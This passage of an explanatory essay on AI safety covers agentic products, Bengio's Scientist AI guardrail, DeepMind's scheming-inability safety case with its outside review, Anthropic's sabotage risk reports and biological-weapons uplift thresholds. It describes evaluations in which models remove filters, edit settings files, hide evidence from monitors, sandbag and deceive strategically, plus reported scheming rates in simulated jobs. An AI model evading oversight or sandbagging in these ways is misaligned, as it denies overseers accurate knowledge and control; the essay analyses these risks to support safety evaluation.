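V leaves out harm done to other people. If we measure harm instead, the same reasoning shows that the worst an agent can do is at least as bad as the worst a tool can do. The proof helps predict what people will want to build, but it is no reason to think the result will be safe. Much of the agency that Gwern describes also stays inside the computer. A program that chooses which images to study next doesn't need an email account, so a developer could let it choose images without giving it access to email.

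### Dots and Muse

For some years, neither side of the dispute seemed to have won. The forum post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides "fairly wrong", because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". Its writer was surprised that so much general ability had arrived without agency. This combination was good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that a broadly capable tool was possible.

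Developers then began adding the second step. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the same supplement as the story of Alice, says they did so because users wanted agents and investors were excited about them. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not anyone wants that.

By late 2026 ordinary consumers could try the result. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). Muse can fill out forms, make reservations and pay bills for people who connect their bank accounts and other online services (Platformer, *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,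 expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps (Bell, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, 2026).

OpenAI unveiled its own agents, called Dots, less than a day after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. They run on the existing GPT-6 Astra model, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) explains that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. On 2 December OpenAI extended them from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

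Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. To make Dots, OpenAI took a model it already had and gave it a computer and access to the user's accounts. But this separation also makes the second step easy to add back, and two of the largest AI developers have now done so for anyone willing to sign up. Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would work as a tool by default has proved much less accurate.

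The numbers are good evidence that people want AI to act for them, but weaker evidence that they want it to act without limits. Some of the 10 million may have tried Muse only once, and setting up an account is a smaller step than handing over a bank login. Users of both products choose which accounts to connect. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that Meta restricted Muse to adults and emphasised its safety and privacy, which suggests that Meta expected customers to care about both.

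The numbers provide almost no evidence about how dangerous the agents are. An agent that can pay bills can lose its user's money, which a map can't do, but that is far less serious than the disasters Yudkowsky had in mind. Even if the agents did no harm in their first few months, that wouldn't show why they hadn't.

### Scientist AI

The most developed modern version of the tool proposal comes from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. Bengio and his colleagues accept that companies may build agents anyway, so they also want the system to be able to check what those agents do.

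They argue that an AI poses a serious risk of escaping human control only if it has intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only output would be probabilities. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make a long-term scheme hard to sustain.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Each theory gets a weight according to Bayes' rule:

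weight of theory ∝ probability of the data given the theory × prior probability of the theory.

The prior favours short theories. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior weight, and two theories fit the data equally well, the one that is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The system averages the theories' predictions by weight instead of choosing one theory. Suppose theories with 90% of the weight predict that a chemical is harmless, and the rest predict that it is deadly. The system would report a 10% chance of death, and a cautious user would avoid the chemical.

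An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies and schemes. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote X" as the observation and "X is true" as one possible explanation, alongside others such as the writer's motives. It could then predict a liar's behaviour without learning to lie.

To guard an agent, the system would estimate the probability that each action the agent proposes will cause harm, and software would block any action whose probability exceeded a set threshold. This partly answers Gwern's point about speed, because a machine reviewer need not take an hour. But it might be expensive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and Forlini reports that OpenAI needed more efficient models before it could offer Dots to its $20 subscribers. Using a second, equally capable model to check every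 step would add to the cost of running such an agent.

By July 2026 the proposal had a formal safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training reward a predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after somebody relies on its predictions. Training then has no direct reason to favour a predictor that steers events. One might still turn up by accident, and they bound the chance of that:

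probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group when possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. C is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million, though nobody has measured either number for a real system. The bound is only as reassuring as the arguments that R and C are small. Serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, which the argument for a small R says few predictors would do by chance, and the argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards this pattern.

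The predictor might contain a hidden optimiser with its own goals, the inner alignment failure that Hubinger and colleagues described. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would have to appear in the predictor's stated explanations or cause persistent errors that training penalises. They admit that a model might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that they haven't fully solved how to extract them.

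Predictions that influence their own outcomes are another difficulty. A trusted forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run on it, while a forecast that it will survive may keep it open. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the choice between them can't be based on accuracy. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave the choice to the software around the predictor, which must follow written rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that the guardrail judge an action by the top of a range of harm estimates. The guardrail could then allow the action, block it or refer it to someone else.

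The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes due to missing data, deliberate misuse, prompts designed to cause wrong predictions, or agents built on top of the predictor. The stage that sorts raw text into claims and facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a safe system, which would still need independent verification and operational controls.

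Those gaps matter because the design is easy to turn back into an agent. A user could ask what to do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe this loop and propose using a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers, but they say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. The guardrail has a similar weakness, since it can stop an agent only if whoever runs the agent submits its actions for checking. A careful company would do that, but someone who wants an agent to break into a hospital's computers would leave the guardrail out.

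## Gemini 2.5 Pro: arguing that a model is not capable of serious harm

A developer that has built a model able to act needs some reason to think it is safe to use. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, companies set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to borrow the practice. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the arguments a developer could make about an AI system into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

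Suppose a bank wants to be sure that a new clerk won't empty the vault. An inability argument would be that the clerk doesn't know how to open it. A control argument would be that the vault needs two keys and a guard is watching, so even a skilled thief would fail. A trustworthiness argument would be that the clerk could rob the vault but is honest. In a deference argument, managers who can no longer judge the clerk themselves rely on an adviser with a good record. When the argument is about AI, the adviser is another AI system, so someone first has to establish that the adviser is trustworthy.

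Inability is the simplest of these to argue, because the developer doesn't need to know what the model is trying to do. Testers give the model tasks that a dangerous system could do and see whether it fails. By contrast, a trustworthiness argument requires predicting behaviour in untested situations, and a control argument requires showing that the safeguards will catch everything that matters.

But inability arguments stop working as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on the other kinds of argument as that happens.

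### Two abilities that a schemer would need

In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model. Their paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. The three-step argument covers use of the model inside the company, where a scheming model might slip flaws into code, skew research or steer people into bad decisions.

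1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were misaligned.

The first step is that severe harm requires both awareness and stealth, and the second is that the model lacks at least one of them. It follows logically that the model is not capable of severe harm, so a critic has to dispute one of the first two steps.

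Situational awareness here means a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. A model that doesn't know who reviews its work can't plan around the reviewer. Stealth is the ability to get past oversight. Phuong and colleagues set a high bar for stealth because they think companies' existing supervision of staff has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. An AI under similar supervision would have to be as skilled as those people to get past it.

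DeepMind assessed the second step with eleven awareness tests and five stealth tests. In many of the awareness tests, the model has to notice that something is limiting it and remove the limit. It may need to turn off a swear-word filter to write an angry email, or give itself access to a tool that somebody has disabled. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which later used the same tests, describes an agent that has to write a long answer although its settings allow only short ones.

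The stealth tests give the model a devious objective and an overseer to avoid. In one, the model works in customer support and has to close as many tickets as it can. Breaking the company's rules saves time, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. DeepMind compared the model's scores with those of people who had done the same tasks.

DeepMind gave the model 50 attempts, along with software that helped it plan and reflect on its reasoning, and reported the results in the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The model never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its best result was restoring the disabled tool in 42% of attempts. It rarely succeeded on three of the five stealth tests, but it succeeded in about 44% of attempts at sabotaging decisions and about 35% at spotting a pattern in the oversight, which DeepMind described as similar to human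 performance. DeepMind concluded that the model often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible strategy.

The awareness results therefore support the conclusion better than the stealth results do. But even 50 failures in 50 attempts are consistent with a success rate of a few per cent. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 6%. A success rate that low matters less for stealth, because an agent that gets caught nineteen times out of twenty won't be running for long. But an agent that fails to notice a settings file alarms nobody, so in daily use it could have thousands of chances to notice it.

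### What six outside reviewers found

In April 2026 a team from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

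The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and found that it had been unusually open about the argument's weak points. They then tried to find ways the argument could fail, as safety engineers do. They judged it by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or regarded it as research.

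The reviewers' first complaint was that DeepMind had never defined "severe harm." In a separate paper, DeepMind describes it as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. A fatal car crash falls below the threshold and human extinction falls above it. The reviewers needed a more precise definition, so they used their own, which was a single incident that costs over $1 billion, kills 100 to 1,000 people, or causes thousands of casualties.

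They next looked for cases in which people under ordinary supervision had done great damage without stealth. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents in which people had access to an important system and the usual checks failed.

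Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, so it was not severe by their definition, but the loss from CrowdStrike's outage was. It is unclear whether DeepMind would count the outage as severe, because a costly outage that engineers can repair may not amount to significant harm to humanity. DeepMind could keep the first step of its argument by reserving "severe" for something much worse than the CrowdStrike outage, but the argument would then not cover disasters of CrowdStrike's size.

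The examples are still a problem for DeepMind's argument. If one bad change can do the damage, a scheming model only has to get that change past a reviewer, which is much easier than deceiving a company for months. The change might not even need to look innocent if the reviewer is tired or approves AI-written code by habit. Google may check its updates better than CrowdStrike did, but Phuong and colleagues described the oversight only in general terms.

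That oversight also makes the argument harder to classify. DeepMind calls it an inability argument, but the stealth a model would need to do harm depends on how closely people watch it, ranging from exceptional stealth under close supervision to none without supervision. Part of the case is therefore about control. Barrett and colleagues noticed the same confusion and reported that DeepMind had deliberately worded its main claim broadly, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

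Phuong and colleagues had anticipated several of these objections. They acknowledged that an AI can work faster than its overseers, that it may have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, and that it might be so good at coding or hacking that people checking its work can't follow what it has done. They also accepted that economic pressure might lead a company to supervise AI less strictly than people. They still thought the case would hold for the near future, and limited it to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers replied that DeepMind hadn't said how large these remaining risks were or why they were acceptable.

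The second step of the argument had problems too. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were versions of one task, in which the model can't finish its work until it edits a settings file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. None of the tests fully matched how people use agents in practice. They mostly ran in a single session, whereas a deployed agent may have memory, tools and documents that give it a good deal of information about where it is. For example, a model that can't work out who reviews its code may find that information in its instructions.

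The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. One required the model to do something forbidden and hide the evidence, and the other to word banned content so that a monitor would miss it. The reviewers regarded the decision-sabotage and oversight-pattern results as weak evidence against the claim. Overall, they judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do these particular tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

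They compared this with other industries where a failure could be catastrophic, in which engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the same arithmetic as before, showing that through testing alone would take about three billion attempts without a failure. No AI developer could run that many realistic tests. No other industry relies on testing alone, and aircraft makers, for example, also use design analysis, operating records and inspections of their working practices. Nobody can yet analyse a large model's design the way an engineer analyses a wing, so this objection applies to every safety case for a current AI model, not only DeepMind's.

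The most basic objection was that the case may not hold for long, because DeepMind is working to give its models many of the abilities whose absence it relies on. Customers want an agent that understands its surroundings, plans several steps ahead and has a good idea of what other people know. Those abilities would also help a scheming model. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in advance what result would show that the case no longer holds.

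### Failing on purpose

All of this assumes that the model did its best. If it was sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming on the tests, its scores are only a lower bound on its ability. DeepMind listed this among the limitations of its results, but Barrett and colleagues found that the company had neither ruled out sandbagging nor applied any technique to counter it.

Sandbagging is especially troublesome for this safety case because a model would need some awareness of its situation to do it. The awareness test is therefore least reliable on the models it is meant to catch. Sandbagging could also distort both the awareness and stealth results, so having two sets of tests adds less protection than it seems to.

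Testers have several ways to look for it. The easiest is to read the model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning to fail. This works only if the model has to write the plan down and doesn't disguise it. Google DeepMind checked how readable Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning was, and rated 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's answer. These results are reassuring for the method, but a transcript can be informative about an answer and still leave something out.

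A stronger check is to train the model on the task. If a short round of training on correct solutions sharply raises the score, the model probably had most of the ability already. This is difficult for the most dangerous tasks, because testers often have no good solutions to train on. Training can also teach the model something new, so testers have to work out how much of the improvement comes from ability it already had.

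Testers can also try to disguise the test, but this is getting harder. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Gemini models sometimes correctly recognised a simulated scenario as an evaluation and usually behaved more safely when they did. Hiding an ability is different from behaving well for an examiner, but both depend on telling a test from real work. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs of concealment, but they may miss forms that nobody has seen before.

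These methods are good at exposing a model that sandbags clumsily or inconsistently, but none can rule out one that does it capably and consistently. The best protection may be to test every model in a series, starting with models too weak to sandbag convincingly. Their low scores probably reflect their real ability, and a later model hiding its progress would have to keep its scores low while the rest of its performance improved.

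Something like that pattern appeared in Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. It solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an established DeepMind cybersecurity set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. On stealth and awareness it did about as well as its predecessors, and in many cases worse. The most likely explanations are that scores on a few tests vary from run to run, and that training a model to be better at hacking doesn't necessarily make it better at spotting patterns in oversight. The model also failed all 13 challenges in a newer, harder hacking set, so it wasn't excellent at everything else. But a flat score is weaker evidence of inability when related skills are rising quickly, and this would have been a good time to check for sandbagging.

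Gemini 2.5 Pro seems unlikely to have been sandbagging. It restored the disabled tool in 42% of attempts but failed completely at other tests that required much the same trick. A model trying to hide that trick would be unlikely to use it so often in one test. DeepMind also saw it struggle with planning over many steps. This evidence supports the scores but falls short of the proof that the reviewers wanted.

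### Google DeepMind after Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind continued to use the argument for later models. In August 2025 it tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. DeepMind skipped a fifth stealth test because earlier models had solved it, and assumed that Deep Think would too. The model matched the human score on the customer-support test and came close to the human score on the test of covering its tracks. DeepMind still judged that the model lacked the abilities needed to undermine human control, although it could not yet rule out that the model could give a dangerous level of help with biological and other weapons.

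Gemini 3 Pro had the same totals, three of eleven and one of four, but Google DeepMind relied more on the argument from limited capability because there was now some evidence against the model's trustworthiness. Outside testers found that it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind accepted that this could affect users, but answered that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it didn't consistently succeed at complicated sabotage and was unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way on its own.

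Google DeepMind made this argument part of its policy in April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of its capability thresholds as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. One of the thresholds is now a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when DeepMind can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

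DeepMind can still release a model that reaches that level. It must then assess the remaining risk periodically, including the risk from important uses inside the company, and add safeguards such as monitoring the chain of thought if the risk is too high. It can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. So once DeepMind can no longer argue that the model is incapable of serious harm, it can argue from control or trustworthiness instead. The evidence for these arguments may be less formal than the evidence for inability, though, because the framework requires a safety case only at the higher "critical" levels.

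Researchers have started to collect the evidence about tendencies that such a decision would need. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes simulated jobs in which Gemini models misbehaved about 2–3% of the time, and up to 8% of the time when a more adversarial auditor ran the simulation. Gemini 3 models produced noticeably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models did. The paper also describes tests that gave models a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, and a chance to sabotage code. In one test, the model had to review an upgrade to scheming-detection software, which a misaligned model would have a reason to block.

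A 2–3% rate in simulations is hard to translate into a real-world risk. Most of the scenarios may encourage misbehaviour much more than ordinary work does, and most of the misbehaviour may be trivial. But if a company runs an agent a million times a day, even a far lower rate would produce incidents daily, and the company's safety would depend on whether the agent can do serious damage before somebody notices.

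By October 2026 Google DeepMind was preparing for that situation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "AI control," with monitoring and prevention, among the measures that keep the model safe. The report's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, two issues the reviewers had wanted DeepMind to address for sabotage.

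### Anthropic's narrower claim

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a series of reports on whether its own models might sabotage its work. One main claim of the first, the *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), was that the model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks. Anthropic supported this with tests of sabotage, of planning to subvert oversight and of sandbagging on research, but said it lacked high confidence that the tests had drawn out everything the model could do. Another main claim was that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and the report also covered monitoring, so Anthropic was already combining arguments from inability, trustworthiness and control.

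In early 2026 the inability claim became narrower. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues first that earlier experience and the way Anthropic trains its models make dangerous goals unlikely, and second that its alignment assessment found none. Its third argument, about inability, is that the model could not undermine that assessment, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also begins its case on sabotage with prior expectations, followed by the alignment assessment.

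The later report uses inability differently. The 2025 claim was that the model would be bad at complicated deception wherever it tried it. In the later report, the main reason for confidence is that Anthropic has examined the model and believes it has no dangerous goals. The report uses the model's limited ability to deceive to argue that it couldn't have fooled the examiners.

The narrower claim is easier to defend, because deceiving a team of specialists who are looking for deception is harder than slipping one bug past a busy colleague. But more depends on it, because if it is false, the evidence of good character is unreliable too. A model able to fool the assessment would pass it whatever its goals were. Anthropic seems to have recognised this. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, separately examines abilities such as secret keeping and opaque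 reasoning, meaning reasoning that doesn't appear in what the model writes. A model that was good at both could plan without a monitor being able to read its plans.

In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "very low." By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low." Anthropic explained in its August risk report that it had become more uncertain after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. So the rating changed because of what models had done, without any model having to cross a capability threshold.

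Anthropic still relies more on inability when assessing automated AI research, where the fear is that a model could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. It rated this risk low for Fable 5.1 because the model remained far less capable than the company's human researchers and engineers. Findings from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, were consistent with that.

It is unclear how long this will last. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) highlighted a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. These percentages don't represent the share of a researcher's job that each model can do, and the drop between the first two shows that progress isn't steady. Mowshowitz also noted that the August report covered events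 only up to 15 July. He wrote that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while."

Both companies therefore argue from inability. DeepMind's policy makes this the default argument until a model reaches the tracked capability level. Anthropic's sabotage reports use it mainly to protect the evidence about the model's goals. Both companies still need it, because limits on a model's abilities reduce what control measures have to stop, and tests of trustworthiness are of little use on a model that can tell it is being tested.

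### The same model somewhere else

A safety case covers a particular model in a particular setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered use inside Google. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether that meant use by DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, whose products reach billions of people. They also noted that a small update, new tools or further training can change what a system can do, so the results for one version don't automatically apply to the next.

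A safety case limited to whether the original model could itself cause a disaster would miss some of the harm that model could lead to later. An AI that helps write monitoring software could leave a gap in it, deliberately or by mistake, that does no harm until a more capable successor finds it. The reviewers considered this fairly unlikely but increasingly plausible.

If someone steals the weights, the model's inability still gives other people some protection. The thief escapes the developer's safeguards and can train away the model's good behaviour, but doesn't gain abilities the model lacks, at least until they improve the model or connect it to better tools. Inability may therefore seem the most durable of the four arguments after a theft. DeepMind's version is less durable because it assumed that a model would need exceptional stealth to get past Google's staff. A thief who wants the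 model to do harm won't supervise it to prevent that, so a stolen copy wouldn't need that stealth.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure to find a settings file is no evidence about a model that a rival company trained on different data. That model must be tested separately, and the rival may not do so. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about its safeguards, which it expects to protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

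## Biological weapons knowledge: when inability could no longer be shown

DeepMind's safety case concerned harm that a model might do of its own accord. With biological weapons, the worry is that someone who wants to kill people will ask a model for help. Developers relied on models' inability here too. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy on severe risks, that its "models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Its tests had shown that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology. It counted harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if economic losses would reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

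That was a strong claim because it covered models without safeguards. If a model knows too little to help an attacker, it hardly matters whether the attacker gets around its refusals or steals its weights. But OpenAI did not expect the claim to hold for long. It thought it was close to building systems that could do new science, and said it would need reliable safeguards. About five weeks later, Anthropic found it could no longer make the same claim about its own best model.

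### Known weapons and new ones

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish help with existing weapons from help with inventing new ones. The table gives OpenAI's definitions from April 2025 and Anthropic's from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. "CB" stands for chemical and biological.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
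| **OpenAI** | *High*: the model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | *Critical*: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work on a regulated or new biological one without human intervention |
| **Anthropic** | *CB-1*: the model significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | *CB-2*: the model can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons |

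The threshold for known weapons is mostly about how many people could carry out an attack. Millions of people have a science degree, and a lack of specialist knowledge is one of the things that stops the few who might want to commit mass murder. The threshold for novel weapons is more about how bad an attack could be. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, trying to build a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Without an AI model's help, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

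OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a developer from arguing that its new model adds nothing because a rival's model already gives the same help. Without one, the bar for "meaningful" help would rise with every release.

OpenAI's 2025 policy required strong safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development for models rated Critical. OpenAI said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

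### Two decisions in the middle of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that in internal tests the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic had pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could constrain them, and Perrigo (2025), in the TIME article, called the launch the first real test of that policy.

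Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers trials of how much the model helped people, probing by experts, and several sets of biology questions. The company concluded from these tests that it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with known weapons. It therefore activated a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had designed the ASL-3 limits on use mainly to prevent chemical and biological attacks by people with fairly modest resources and expertise.

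OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It had not done this for any earlier model. OpenAI wrote in the agent's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm, and that the rating was a precaution.

Both companies added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous, although neither had shown that they were. Waiting for proof would have been riskier, since the clearest proof would be an attack. An unnecessary filter annoys biologists and loses some sales, but thousands of people could die if a necessary one were missing.

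### The zone of ambiguity

In a February 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, either.

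Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could give a novice dangerous help. Suppose also that any model with this ability would pass the quick tests. If half of all harmless models would pass too, a pass raises the chance to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. If 95% of harmless models would pass, the chance rises only to about 10.5%, and the developer has learned almost nothing. A model that failed would almost certainly lack the ability, so the quick tests were very useful as long as models failed them.

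Better evidence requires watching people attempt laboratory work with a model's help, which is slow. Anthropic supported one extensive trial and still called the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case. Being unable to rule out a danger may be enough for a company deciding how to release its own product, but a government is likely to want more evidence before it imposes costs on a whole industry. Some other companies did adopt filters for biological weapons similar to Anthropic's, but voluntarily.

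### 153 novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The research group Active Site ran an unusually large trial to test whether novices could use such a model to do the laboratory work itself. Hong and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

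The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use only the internet. The other could also switch freely between leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block some answers, so the trial came closer to measuring the models' knowledge than what the public could get from them.

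The participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. They worked alone and without human guidance, and they could read online forums but not post questions. Hong and colleagues registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable measure of success afterwards.

Hong and colleagues found that only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) completed the core work. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), and neither were the differences on the individual tasks.

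The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would have detected the increase at most about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make the work easy for novices, but poor evidence that they made no difference.

The models also appeared to help somewhat. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 more detailed measures. Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further through the steps. They described the benefit as modest.

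The failures in both groups suggest that a lack of laboratory skill was a large part of what held people back. This barrier is unusual because it doesn't depend on any AI developer. A filter on Claude doesn't stop an attacker from using a rival's chatbot, but if the physical work is hard, it remains hard whichever model the attacker consults.

The trial can't show whether the barrier is still as high, because it tested models from the summer of 2025 and developers have released several more capable generations since then. It also tested only novices, and people who already have laboratory skills might gain more from good advice because they can carry it out. The trial's lasting lesson may be that a model can beat most experts on a written test without making a novice competent.

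A repeat with current models would be valuable, though even a large effect might not raise the risk of attacks by as much. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and most people who acquire the skill have no wish to hurt anyone.

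### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic still had no definite answer about known weapons when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In its summary of the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) judged Opus 5.5 broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as past the CB-1 threshold, so it treated Opus 5.5 the same way. The precaution of May 2025 had become routine. Anthropic also wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the threshold.

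In October Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast, and relatively cheap model for high-volume work, and treated it as past the CB-1 threshold too. Because Haiku was not among the most capable models, Anthropic assessed its biological abilities only with automated tests. A developer that puts safeguards only on its best model may therefore leave weaker models without safeguards they now need.

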